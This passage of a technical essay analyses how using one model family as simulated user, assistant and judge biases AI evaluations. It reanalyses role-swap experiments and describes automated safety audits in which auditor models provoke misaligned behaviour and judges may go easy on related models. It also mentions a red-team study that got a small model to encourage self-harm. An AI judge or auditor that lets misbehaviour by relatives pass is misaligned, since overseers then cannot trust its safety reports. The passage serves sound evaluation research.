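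Wrong reference labels could explain much of this. If 4% of the labels were wrong and each judge independently erred on 4% of pairs, the judges would appear to err together on the mislabelled pairs. Their measured accuracy would be about 92%, and the correlation between their errors would be about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found little change when they flipped up to 10% of the labels at random, but they report this check for open-weight judges that were right only about 63% of the time. Those judges make so many mistakes of their own that a few wrong labels have little effect.

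*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found much less overlap between the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 when they checked agents' work against set criteria. The overlap averaged 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. GPT-5.4 was particularly strict on coding and often treated optional conditions as requirements. Changing vendor may therefore help more with detailed criteria than with general knowledge. But low overlap does not prove that the models err independently. If overlap means the number of cases both models misjudged divided by the number at least one misjudged, two independent judges with error rates of 20% would have an overlap of only 11%.

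How similar two models are may matter more than whether they belong to the same family. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that models accepted more wrong solutions from models whose answers resembled their own, both within and across families.

### Cultural context as a blind spot

In *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) studied judgements that may depend on culture. They recruited five annotators from each of 12 countries. Each annotator read 31 short texts and decided whether an assistant showed a problem behaviour fully, partly or not at all. In one text, the user blames an illness on *usog*, a Filipino folk belief. The assistant rejects this but agrees to record a visit alongside the symptoms for a doctor to read. The annotators had to decide whether this practical help validates the belief.

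Only one of the eleven questions of this kind received the same majority answer in all 12 countries. For example, annotators from Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria were stricter about implied stereotypes than those from the other countries. Ayad and colleagues then gave the texts to four judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The judges' verdicts varied less between countries than the annotators' did, and tended towards one "modal" view. Judges from all three companies did this, so switching from one of these companies to another would not solve the problem.

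When one model family fills all three roles, all three could miss the same cultural error. An assistant might overlook what a remark means to a Filipino family, a simulated Filipino user might not object, and the judge might see nothing wrong. In the main experiment in *CuBEs*, Gemini 3 Flash played the users and judged 13 assistants, one of which, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is from the same family. Ayad and colleagues also used Gemini 3 Flash as the judge when they compared candidates for the simulated user, so its own judgments contributed to its selection.

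Such a blind spot is hard to detect from the scores. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8.78 out of 10 for political bias when the scenario named no country, but 2.72 across the 12 countries. Ayad and colleagues interpret the difference as a change in the assistant's behaviour. But a judge that recognises political bias less readily in unfamiliar settings would also give lower scores, and we can't tell from a single judge's scores which explanation is right.

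The human labels are also an uncertain standard. Agreement between annotators from the same country was low, at 0.280 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and ranged from 0.103 in France to 0.543 in Nigeria. With only five annotators per country, some majority labels will differ between countries by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote separate versions of the texts for each country, so some differences may come from the texts. The judges may have ignored some of this noise as well as real cultural differences.

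### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared blind spot

If two judges give pass-or-fail verdicts and each is wrong at rate $e$, the share of cases on which they agree is

$$1 - 2e + 2P(\text{both wrong})$$

If two judges each get 10% of pass/fail verdicts wrong, they agree on 82% of cases when their errors are independent and on 100% when they err on the same cases. For a given error rate, agreement is therefore highest when the second judge makes all the same errors as the first and adds no information. A simulated user's satisfaction also adds little if the simulated user shares the judges' false beliefs.

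*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges agreed more with each other than with human labels, and that their errors stayed correlated when vendors' higher-tier models did the judging. Adding judges from more model families also has limits. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges from seven families provided only about as much information as two independent judges. To find errors the models share, evaluators need evidence other than the models' judgments.

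### Planted errors

One way to get such evidence is to plant errors and count how many the judge finds. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, started with correct records of agents working in a simulated hospital system. Each of 416 copies received one error, such as a tenfold overdose or a missing laboratory check. Six open-weight judges from three families then assessed the correct and faulty versions separately. The measure is

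$$\Delta = \frac{b_{10} - b_{01}}{n}$$

where $b_{10}$ is the number of pairs in which the judge flagged only the faulty version, $b_{01}$ is the number in which it flagged only the correct one, and $n$ is the number of pairs. A judge that flags everything scores zero.

This correction matters because judges that saw only the agent's final answer flagged 56% of the correct versions. For errors that left the answer unchanged, their $\Delta$ was about zero, compared with 0.75 when they saw the agent's actions, its reasoning and the hospital system's responses. A judge from another family would not have helped if it saw only the final answer, because the answer didn't contain the evidence. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) also found that judges miss defects when the evidence lies outside what they can see.

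Ghafouri compared the judges with two programs, the benchmark's own grader and a separate set of rules that checks each step.

| Planted error | Number | Benchmark grader | Step checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped laboratory check | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Wrong medical code | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Misreported value | 60 | 100% | 70% | 35% |
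| All eight error types | 416 | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The judges had particular trouble with misreported values. In nine of 40 reviewed "safe" verdicts, the judge acknowledged in its explanation that a value contradicted the patient's record but passed the case anyway. Better knowledge would not have prevented those mistakes, because the judges had already noticed the contradictions.

The step checker and the judges' majority vote together caught 97% of the errors. If their misses were independent, both would miss 0.29 × 0.13 = 3.8% of the errors, which is close to the 3% they did miss. Combining the six judges only raised $\Delta$ from 0.81 for the best single judge to about 0.85, because their errors largely overlapped. Judges also caught fewer errors in the records of agents from their own family, but this difference disappeared after Ghafouri accounted for the type of error.

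The source of a planted error affects what the test can show. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) altered the passages that assistants had to use, for example changing a 48% rise in basketball attendance to 35%. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered from the altered passages, then judged all the answers against the original passages. When an answer repeated the planted error, the model that had written it caught the error only 0.5 percentage points less often than the other two (95% interval from 2.7 points less to 1.7 points more).

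This is good evidence against broad self-leniency in that task, but it does not test for shared false beliefs, because the errors came from the passages and the judges had the correct text. A test for shared false beliefs would need mistakes that models in the family make unprompted, confirmed as mistakes by a program or an expert. Evaluators could insert these mistakes into the assistant's replies and record whether the simulated user objects and whether the judge flags them. That would measure the second and third probabilities in the formula for unnoticed failures.

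Using a model to validate the planted errors can weaken the test. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) uses GPT-5.6 Luna to check whether each planted medical error could plausibly change a patient's diagnosis or treatment, in addition to automatic checks and a review by clinicians. If the model wrongly classifies an error as unimportant, it may reject a case that would have exposed that weakness.

### Executable checks and expert review

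Programmed checks don't rely on the models' beliefs, but they cover only what their programmers thought to include. For this reason, the benchmark grader in Ghafouri's study accepted all 38 skipped laboratory checks. *EngTrace* (2025), a test of engineering reasoning, planted 60 conceptual errors that misstated a rule, criterion or formula without changing any digits. Its automatic checks found none, and four judges labelled at most about a third as errors.

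Experts can find errors that both programs and models miss. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), a model's grades for answers to a Polish legal qualification exam differed substantially from human assessments. Experts should read a random sample of the conversations that the judge passed, because disagreements between models will not reveal errors that every model missed. In the invented example with 5.6% unnoticed failures, a sample of 50 passed conversations would have a 95% chance of containing at least one failure. With 1.2%, the chance would be 48%.

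Human reviewers also miss some errors. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that both human readers and models had more trouble spotting missing steps in an argument than contradictions or fabricated claims. An expert who lists what a good reply must contain before reading the conversation is less likely to overlook something the assistant left out.

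## What happens when the simulated user and the judge are replaced together?

Regrading finished conversations with a judge from another family is the easiest check on a single-family loop. It can reveal whether the original judge favours assistants from its own family, but it cannot test the simulated user. Suppose the simulated user mentions its deadline in the second turn when talking to an assistant from its own family, but waits until the fifth with any other assistant. A new judge would grade the same transcripts, so the related assistant would still benefit from learning the deadline early. Testing for this kind of help requires new conversations with a different simulated user, which *Claw-Eval* ran.

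### Claw-Eval's role swap

The multi-turn part of the benchmark has 38 consultations: 10 in science and technology, 13 in social science and 15 in business. In one of them, the simulated user is about five years into a 30-year mortgage and has savings for an early repayment. The assistant has to find out the outstanding principal, the interest rate, the repayment scheme and the number of instalments already paid. The user reveals such facts only when asked, and the conversation lasts at most eight rounds.

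Claude Opus 4.6 normally plays the user and judges the result, and it is also one of the 14 assistants. To test for self-preference, the researchers gave both roles to Gemini 3.1 Pro and then to GPT-5.4, and reran every conversation for three assistants. The scores below are the share of tasks on which the assistant reached the pass mark of 0.75 in all three attempts, with the number of tasks in brackets.

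| Assistant | Claude as user and judge | Gemini as user and judge | GPT as user and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% (26) | 63.2% (24) | 50.0% (19) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.8% (25) | 57.9% (22) | 34.2% (13) |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.5% (23) | 55.3% (21) | 47.4% (18) |

With 38 tasks, one task is worth 2.6 points, and all nine percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks.

Claude ranks first whether Claude, Gemini or GPT serves as both simulated user and judge. Gemini ranks second when Claude or Gemini fills the two roles, and GPT ranks second when GPT fills them. *Claw-Eval* points out that Claude's lead over the runner-up is no larger with Claude in the two roles (2.6 points) than with Gemini (5.3) or GPT (2.6).

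The runner-up changes between columns, however. In the last two, the runner-up also plays the user and the judge, and any advantage it gets from that would shrink Claude's lead. Claude's leads over the average of the same two rivals are 5.3, 6.6 and 9.2 points. This lead is smallest when Claude is the user and judge, which supports the researchers' conclusion more strongly than their own comparison does.

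Claude's first place depends on the measure. In the original setting, Gemini had a higher average score than Claude, at 80.2% against 79.6%. *Claw-Eval* reports only the stricter pass rate for the swapped roles.

### The baseline changes the answer

*Claw-Eval* also estimates own-family effects for the other two models, using the Claude column as the baseline. When GPT takes over both roles, the GPT assistant loses 13.1 points and the other two lose 25.0 on average, so GPT appears to gain about 12 points from its own family. When Gemini takes over, the Gemini assistant loses 7.9 points and the other two lose about 5.2 each, which looks like a small own-family penalty. *Claw-Eval* concludes that own-family effects "are measurable and differ in sign".

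But the Claude column is not neutral, because it has its own good and bad matches. Double-centring, the correction that Awuni and colleagues applied to judges, uses all three columns. For the GPT assistant with GPT in the other two roles, it starts with the 18 tasks passed, subtracts the row mean of 20.67 and the column mean of 16.67, and adds back the overall mean of 21.22. The result is about 1.9 tasks, or 5.0 points. The same calculation for every cell gives these residuals, in percentage points:

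| Assistant | Claude as user and judge | Gemini as user and judge | GPT as user and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | **−1.2** | −0.3 | +1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.1 | **+2.3** | −6.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.9 | −2.0 | **+5.0** |

The own-family residuals, in bold, are slightly negative for Claude and positive for the other two. Gemini's apparent penalty has become a bonus. The Gemini assistant did unusually well with Claude as user and judge, so its result with its own family looks poor next to that column. If the GPT column were the baseline instead, the researchers' method would give Gemini a bonus of 13.2 points rather than a penalty of 2.6. The estimate for GPT is steadier, at 11.8 points against the Claude column and 10.5 against the Gemini column. (These figures are larger than the residuals because double-centring compares each cell with averages that include the cell itself.)

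The largest residual is for an unrelated pair, the Gemini assistant with GPT as user and judge. Residuals in each row and column sum to zero, so this poor result raises the own-family residuals for Gemini and GPT, the two that are positive. If Gemini had passed 17 tasks in that pairing instead of 13, the own-family residuals would be zero for Claude, zero for Gemini and +2.6 for GPT.

### What 38 tasks can show

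The three own-family residuals are −0.4, +0.9 and +1.9 tasks. The matched cells average 3.1 points more than the unmatched ones, or about 1.2 tasks out of 38.

Chance alone could produce a difference of that size. In the original setting, Claude passed 34 tasks at least once but only 26 all three times, so eight tasks had mixed results. Gemini had 10 such tasks and GPT had 11. An assistant would typically have about 10 if it had a 50% chance of passing each attempt on 13 tasks, or an 80% chance on 20 tasks, and always passed or always failed the rest. The number of tasks it passed all three times would then vary between reruns with a standard deviation of 1.2 tasks in the first case and 2.2 in the second.

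If all nine cells vary by that much independently, the 3.1-point average advantage has a standard error of 2.2 to 4.2 points. The results are therefore consistent with no advantage or with one of several points. GPT's residual of 5.0 has a standard error of 2.1 to 3.9, so it is suggestive at best.

The pass mark can also create residuals when the judge favours no assistant. Suppose GPT as judge scores every assistant 0.05 lower than Claude does. Work that Claude would have scored 0.78 now falls below the 0.75 pass mark, while work it would have scored 0.85 still passes. An assistant with many results just above 0.75 would therefore lose far more passes than the others, even though the judge is equally strict with all of them. This may be what happened to the Gemini assistant. Average scores from the swapped runs would help to test this, since an equal deduction lowers every average by the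 same amount.

### Which of the two roles is responsible?

Even a much larger version of this experiment would leave the cause open. When model family $f$ fills both roles, the residual for assistant $a$ combines three things:

$$\gamma_{af} = \gamma^{\text{user}}_{af} + \gamma^{\text{judge}}_{af} + \gamma^{\text{both}}_{af}$$

The first term is how much better or worse the assistant performs with this simulated user, and the second is how much this judge favours the assistant. The third arises only from the combination of user and judge, for example if the judge gives extra weight to thanks from a user whose writing resembles its own. A residual of +5 could come from a judge that adds 5 points and a user that has no effect, or from a judge that adds 8 points and a user that lowers the assistant's score by 3.

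On average, the three assistants passed 64.9% of tasks with Claude as both simulated user and judge, 58.8% with Gemini and 43.9% with GPT. *Claw-Eval* attributes the drops to users that release information at different rates and judges that differ in leniency. Because both roles were swapped together, these averages also cannot show how much of each drop came from the user and how much from the judge.

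Having all three models judge every conversation would have been enough to separate the roles, without any new conversations. The nine cells already pair each of the three assistants with each of the three simulated users, in 9 × 38 × 3 = 1,026 conversations, so the extra grading would have completed a 3 × 3 × 3 design. Regrading alone cannot test the loop, but it becomes informative once the simulated user has also changed.

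A small experiment in *BLOOM-WILT* (2026) shows what replacing the simulated user and judge together can hide. The study tests a way to provoke unwanted behaviour, in this case getting Qwen3.5-4B to encourage self-harm. One model generates the scenarios and inputs, a role similar to a simulated user's, and a judge scores whether the behaviour is present.

| Generator | Judge | Behaviour present |
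|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | Gemma 4 | 99.5% |
| Gemma 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemma 4 | 97.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.6% |

Replacing both roles at once lowers the score by 9.9 points. Replacing only the judge lowers it by 3.5, and replacing only the generator by 1.8. The remaining 4.6 points appear only when Sonnet fills both roles. Sonnet was therefore strictest on conversations that started from its own scenarios. If self-preference led a judge to favor such conversations, it would have been more lenient on them. Part of the 4.6 may come from the upper limit of the scale, since scores close to 100% leave little room for differences between judges. Neither model is related to the Qwen assistant, so the experiment cannot show the effect of using an assistant from the same family.

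### A judge swap with the simulated user left in place

Replacing only the judge can still be useful when the question is narrower. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) had eight models do the same tasks with and without a prompt telling them to answer as a persona, such as a cardiologist or a data scientist. Qwen3.5-397B was one of the eight assistants, played the user in the follow-up turns and was the main judge. Three of the other assistants were smaller Qwen models.

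To check the judge, Ji and colleagues had three unrelated models also score 200 pairs of responses by Qwen3.5-397B, using the same checklists. Each figure is the average change in score, on a scale from 1 to 5, when the assistant had a persona.

| Measure | Qwen3.5-397B | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural fidelity | +0.49 | +0.63 | +0.60 | +0.52 |
| Expert depth | +0.35 | +0.37 | +0.28 | +0.05 |
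| Avoiding unsupported specifics | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.16 | −0.20 |
| Domain correctness | +0.08 | +0.02 | −0.07 | −0.15 |
| Consistency across turns | +0.11 | +0.12 | −0.45 | −0.40 |

The gain in procedural fidelity (whether a plan or a piece of code is complete and usable) held under every judge. Expert depth and unsupported specifics also changed in the same direction under every judge, although Claude's scores showed almost no gain in depth. Domain correctness and consistency improved in Qwen's and Gemini's scores but got worse in GPT's and Claude's. Ji and colleagues therefore treat those two results as specific to their main judge.

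Family favouritism is a poor explanation for the reversals. Gemini is unrelated to Qwen and gave nearly the same results. More importantly, Qwen3.5-397B wrote both responses in every pair, so any fixed bonus a judge gives to Qwen text cancels out. Only a bonus that depends on the persona could change the difference. The swap mostly tests whether judges agree on what a persona improves.

Replacing the simulated user and the judge together leaves a comparison between families untested. In the full benchmark, with Qwen as the judge, the persona raised expert depth by an average of 0.96 points for the four Qwen assistants and 0.24 for the other four. For procedural fidelity, the gains were 0.69 and 0.17. Qwen models may respond more strongly to personas, or the Qwen judge may score their way of responding more highly. Length explains part of the difference, because personas lengthened the Qwen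 models' responses the most. Among Qwen pairs of similar length, the gain in expert depth fell by about half, and the gain in procedural fidelity by about two thirds. Explaining the rest of the difference would require unrelated judges to score the other four assistants too.

The same Qwen model played the simulated user throughout. This matters most for consistency across turns, which the judge scores over the whole conversation. A different simulated user might have asked follow-up questions that made it easier or harder for the assistant to stay consistent, but all four judges read the same questions.

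Ji and colleagues measured one result without a judge model. They added constraints such as "no commas" or a fixed closing phrase to the prompts, and a program checked whether the assistant had obeyed. With a persona, strict compliance fell in all eight models, by 17 to 30 percentage points. The average drop was 24.1 points in the four non-Qwen assistants, so the finding doesn't depend on Qwen assistants either.

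### Automated safety audits

Audits of how models behave under pressure often use the same arrangement. An auditor model invents a situation and talks to the model under test, and a judge scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception. The auditor is a simulated user that can also write the system instructions, fake tool results and rewind the conversation to try another approach. In one such audit in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge.

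Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), the open-source tool behind that audit, came with a test of every pairing of auditor and judge among five models: GPT-5, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. Each auditor ran 111 scenarios on each of 14 models, which produced 555 transcripts per tested model. All five judges scored every transcript, giving 2,775 scores per tested model, so differences between judges cannot come from the auditor.

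GPT-5 as judge rated GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini as less misaligned than the other judges did, while its scores for other models were closer to theirs. Family preference would produce this pattern, and general leniency would not explain it. o4-mini as judge also gave low misalignment scores, but to every model. Anthropic calls the evidence of family preference slight and reports no comparable pattern for the Claude judges, although it had tuned the judging prompt for Claude Opus 4.1.

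The results for auditors are harder to interpret. GPT-5 seemed better than the other auditors at eliciting misaligned behaviour from Claude Sonnet models. Claude auditors may be more lenient with other Claude models, but the Gemini and o4-mini auditors also found less misaligned behaviour than GPT-5 did. With an earlier version of the auditor's instructions, o4-mini had elicited much more misaligned behaviour than the others, so an auditor's apparent strength depends heavily on its prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro confused itself with the model under test in about 10% of transcripts.

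Anthropic averaged the scores over all 25 combinations to reduce such biases. But averaging dilutes family preference unevenly, because two of the five judges are Claude models, two are OpenAI models and one is a Gemini model. If every judge lowered its relatives' misalignment scores by $b$, the average would fall by $0.4b$ for a Claude or OpenAI model, by $0.2b$ for a Gemini model and not at all for Grok 4 or Kimi K2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, which roughly tied for the best safety profile, both belong to families with two judges. Family preference cannot fully explain this result, because earlier Claude models had the same two related judges and scored about twice as high for cooperating with misuse.

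Anthropic has since handed development of Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that others will see Petri's results as neutral. The tool is now independent of any AI developer, but its users still choose which models act as simulated user, assistant and judge.

*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) measures how much each role affects an audit's scores. Its tool, SimpleAudit, scores models on Norwegian safety scenarios. In the main test, Qwen3.5 models of different sizes filled all three roles, and some of the tested models had their refusal behaviour removed. The effect sizes were 0.52 for the tested model, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge, where 1 would mean that a role explains all the variation left over by the other two.

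Those figures cannot reveal an own-family effect because every tested model was a Qwen model, leaving no unrelated model for comparison. The analysis also adds up one effect per role and has no term for particular pairs, where favouritism would appear. Gautam and colleagues later used GPT-5 as an auditor and judge, but the tested models were still all Qwen.

GPT-5's ratings give a rough check on the Qwen judges. The two largest Qwen judges gave a mild rating or a pass to about 10% of the cases GPT-5 had rated serious. When GPT-5 regraded its own serious cases, it did the same for 4%. The extra six points could come from leniency towards a related model or from weaker judgement. Ability clearly matters, since the smallest Qwen judge missed 44% of the serious cases.

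Gautam and colleagues recommend using one model as both auditor and judge by default, because it saves computation and the judge's leniency mostly cancels out in a comparison between two models. That holds if the judge is equally lenient to both. If one model comes from the judge's family and the judge favours it, the difference in scores includes that bias. This problem did not arise in Gautam and colleagues' case study, where a Qwen model audited and judged Borealis and Gemma 3 models.

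## Which choices of models keep the roles apart?

The usual remedy for a single-family loop is to use a judge from another family, but the simulated user and the assistant still share a family. The new judge also differs from the old one in leniency, so the change in one assistant's score doesn't show how much the old judge favored its own family. Other designs provide more information, though most of them cost more to run.

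### A model with three roles

Let $Y_{auj}$ be the average score of assistant $a$ when it talks to simulated user $u$ and judge $j$ grades the conversations:

$$Y_{auj} = \mu + \alpha_a + \beta_u + \delta_j + \gamma^{\text{user}}_{au} + \gamma^{\text{judge}}_{aj} + \eta_{uj} + \tau_{auj}$$

The first four terms are the overall mean, the assistant's capability, how easy the user is to serve and how lenient the judge is. The next three are interactions between pairs of roles, and $\tau_{auj}$ is the effect specific to the combination of all three. The own-family effects on the assistant are $\gamma^{\text{user}}_{ff}$ and $\gamma^{\text{judge}}_{ff}$, where the assistant shares family $f$ with the user or the judge, respectively. The term $\eta_{ff}$ is the extra credit a judge gives to conversations with a user from its own family. If every assistant has the same user and judge, this term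 raises all their scores equally and does not change their ranking.

Three model families give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations of simulated user, assistant and judge. These require only nine sets of conversations, because the judge grades finished conversations and all three judges can grade the same set. The 27 average scores are exactly enough to estimate one overall mean, six differences between single models, twelve pair effects and eight triple effects.

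To find the effect of sharing a family with the user, evaluators average over the judges and then double-centre the table of assistants and users:

$$\gamma^{\text{user}}_{ff} = \bar Y_{ff\cdot} - \bar Y_{f\cdot\cdot} - \bar Y_{\cdot f\cdot} + \bar Y_{\cdots}$$

A dot marks a role that the average runs over. Averaging over the users instead gives $\gamma^{\text{judge}}_{ff}$.

If each of the nine sets contains 300 independent conversations, and each conversation either succeeds or fails, the difference in success rate between the three matched sets and the six unmatched ones has a standard error of at most $0.5/\sqrt{600}$, or 2 percentage points. That is usually precise enough to detect an own-family advantage of 6 points, but not one of 2 points.

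That design needs 2,700 conversations, which would cost $243 at the 9 cents that Dou and colleagues paid for each simulated tutoring conversation. Agents that use tools are more expensive. In *Claw-Eval*, one run of a tool-use task cost $0.63 with Claude Opus 4.6, $0.54 with GPT-5.4 and $0.51 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so 900 runs with each model would cost about $1,500 in total, not counting the simulated users.

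### Smaller designs

Evaluators who want to measure only one of the effects can collect less data. The table assumes three assistants from three families. A set of grades is one judge's scores for one set of conversations.

| Design | Sets of conversations | Sets of grades | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user and one judge, both from outside families | 3 | 3 | No own-family effect, because none can occur |
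| One user, three judges | 3 | 9 | Assistant and judge from one family |
| Three users, one judge | 9 | 9 | Assistant and user from one family |
| Three users with one judge, plus two more judges for one of the users | 9 | 15 | Both of these effects |
| Three single-family loops and six combinations of three different families | 9 | 9 | The total effect of a single-family loop |
| Full crossing | 9 | 27 | Every pair effect and the triple effect |

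With three users and one judge, the judge can favour one assistant, but only if the bonus is the same with every user. For example, if a Gemini judge adds 6 points to the Gemini assistant's grade whichever user the assistant talks to, the bonus is part of that assistant's average and double-centring removes it. The designs with 9 or 15 sets of grades that isolate one pair all rely on that kind of assumption, namely that $\tau$ is zero.

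In the design with three loops, the judge comes from the same family as the user and the assistant if they share one, and from the third family if they don't. Each family fills each role once in the loops and twice in the other six combinations, so capability, ease and leniency cancel when we subtract the average score of the other combinations from that of the loops. The difference is the total that a single-family loop adds to a score, including $\eta_{ff}$, but we can't tell from it which pair of roles is responsible.

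Testing two families takes only four sets of conversations and eight sets of grades, but it gives only the average own-family effect across both. A third family is necessary to find out whether, say, GPT models benefit and Claude models don't.

In most benchmarks, grading a conversation costs less than producing it, because the judge reads the transcript once while the user and the assistant take turns writing it. Cutting the sets of grades from 27 to 15 therefore saves little compared with the cost of producing the nine sets of conversations. *Claw-Eval*'s role swap produced all nine sets of conversations but only one set of grades for each.

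### Why three families are too few for strict separation

A stricter rule is that the user, the assistant and the judge must come from different families. With only three families, this rule makes it impossible to rank the assistants, because each of the six permitted combinations contains every family exactly once. Suppose family A's assistant were 5 points better, its user 5 points easier to serve and its judge 5 points more lenient. All six scores would rise by 5 points, just as they would if the baseline score were 5 points higher for every family. The scores therefore can't distinguish a better assistant from A from a higher baseline.

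To keep the roles strictly separate, a benchmark has to use the same simulated user and the same judge for every assistant, and take them from two different families that it doesn't test. Testing three families this way requires five in total. The two extra families can't be ranked, which is a real drawback because the developers whose models make the best judges and simulated users often make the assistants that people most want to compare.

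### An unrelated judge can still take sides

When judge $C$ grades assistants $A$ and $B$ after conversations with the same user, and the user has no special match with either, the difference between their scores is

$$(\alpha_A - \alpha_B) + (\gamma^{\text{judge}}_{AC} - \gamma^{\text{judge}}_{BC})$$

Choosing $C$ from a third family ensures that neither $\gamma$ is an own-family effect. The two values can still differ, though, and if $C$'s judgements suit $A$ better than $B$, the comparison is still unfair.

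The HealthBench results of Pombal and colleagues show how large this difference can be. Relative to the majority vote of five judges, using GPT-5 as the judge shifted the comparison between GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick by 2.1 points in GPT-5's favour. Among judges unrelated to either model, Gemma 3 27B shifted it by 11.6 points in Maverick's favour, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted it by 0.5 points in GPT-5's favour.

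Both replacement judges satisfy the third-family rule, but one nearly removes the error and the other makes it more than five times as large. The vote is an imperfect reference, partly because Maverick and both replacement judges took part in it while GPT-5 did not. Gemma's result probably has little to do with any closeness to Llama, because Gemma underrated strong answers generally. It scored GPT-5 too low by 7.5 points and gpt-oss-120B too low by 5.2. An unrelated judge may therefore do more harm than a related one if it is worse at recognising good answers.

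Different model families are also likely to be related. Li and colleagues found that a judge may favour a model from another developer if that model learned from the judge's text. Pombal and colleagues suspect that most models are related to some degree through distillation (training one model on another's output) or similar training data, and they consider how to measure this an open question. Evaluators can't detect the problem with a single outside judge. With two or three accurate ones, they can at least see whether the assistants' ranking depends on the judge. The same applies to simulated users, although checking them requires new conversations.

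### EYT-Bench: a separation rule and its exceptions

Gong and colleagues require strict separation in EYT-Bench but use Gemini 3.1 Pro as both simulated user and judge. In the 200 conversations where Gemini 3.1 Pro is also the assistant, one model fills all three roles. If Google's four Gemma 4 variants count as relatives of Gemini, six of the seventeen assistants share a family with the simulated user and judge.

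For the other assistants, only the simulated user and the judge come from the same model family. This overlap enters through $\eta$, so it can raise or lower these assistants' scores but should not change their order unless the judge's response to the user depends on the assistant. The main uncertainty is where the Gemini models rank.

To check for bias, Gong and colleagues had DeepSeek V4 Pro regrade a small sample of conversations, whose size they give as 46 in one place and 42 in another. The sample covers 11 of the 34 combinations of an assistant and a set of personas, with an average of about four conversations for each of the 11. They conclude that the new judge is stricter by a roughly constant amount, that it ranks the assistants in the same order, and that any remaining self-preference is at most 0.66 points on a five-point scale.

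The changes in empathy scores range from −61 to +31 points on a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of 26. A constant difference in strictness would instead lower every assistant's score by about the same amount.

| Assistant | Empathy score in the full test | Change with DeepSeek as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8 | +9.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.4 | −61.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 72.2 | −17.0 |
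| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.7 | −17.0 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 69.0 | −7.0 |

The five scores in the full test lie within 5 points of each other, but the changes under the new judge differ by up to 71 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led Seed 2.0 Pro by 4.4 points in the full test, and it would have needed a lead of more than 54 points in the sampled conversations to stay ahead under the new judge. The table doesn't prove that the order changed, because the scores in the sample may have been far from the averages in the full test. But with about four conversations for each assistant, the swap is no evidence that the order of closely matched models is stable.

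The bound doesn't hold either, because 0.66 is an average over all eleven combinations, and only two of them involve Gemini assistants. If the Gemini judge had given both Gemini assistants an extra point out of five and otherwise agreed with DeepSeek, the average change would have been 2/11, or 0.18 points, and the same reasoning would have wrongly bounded the one-point bonus at 0.18. A Gemini judge with no favouritism would also have produced the 0.66 average if it had scored every combination 0.66 points higher than DeepSeek.

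Comparing the Gemini assistants with the rest is a better use of the same data. When DeepSeek replaced Gemini as judge, the empathy scores of the two Gemini assistants rose by an average of 20.4 points, while those of the other nine fell by 20.2. Persona alignment scores fell by 5.2 points for the Gemini assistants and 14.6 for the others. Scores for how human the conversation felt rose by 4.3 points for the Gemini assistants and fell by 15.8 for the others. If the Gemini judge had favoured its own family, the Gemini assistants should have lost more than the others when it was replaced. They did better on all three measures, which is evidence against self-preference, but it is weak evidence because it comes from two combinations with a handful of conversations.

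The replacement judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, also overlaps with the models being tested, because it graded itself and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Their empathy scores fell by an average of 1.1 points after the swap, compared with 25.7 for the seven combinations unrelated to either judge. DeepSeek may favour its own family, or the sample may be too small to support any conclusion.

The judges' ratings of how satisfied the user would be with the outcome were more stable, and did not change at all in eight of the eleven combinations. Gong and colleagues recommend this measure for comparisons between papers. Its stability may be partly due to the narrow range of scores, since most assistants averaged between 80 and 93 out of 100 with the second set of personas.

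In a small human pilot with five annotators and 59 turns, the Gemini judge was most lenient with Claude Sonnet 4.6. It scored Sonnet 16 points higher for empathy than the annotators did, about twice its average excess of 7.8 points. The annotators could see the judge's scores, which probably moved their own scores closer to the judge's. If this pattern holds in a larger sample, the Gemini judge's largest bias favours a model from an unrelated family, and requiring the judge and assistant to come from different families would not prevent it.

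DeepSeek's regrading also doesn't test the effect of the simulated user. EYT-Bench could measure that effect by rerunning the two Gemini assistants and two unrelated ones with a simulated user from an outside family, which would take 800 new conversations. A proper test of the judge would have a model from a family not among the assistants regrade the existing 3,400 conversations.

### What a panel of judges adds

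A panel averages the scores of several judges or takes a majority vote. If the errors of $n$ judges all have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1 + (n-1)\rho]$$

Independent judges would give $\sigma^2/n$, so the panel is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

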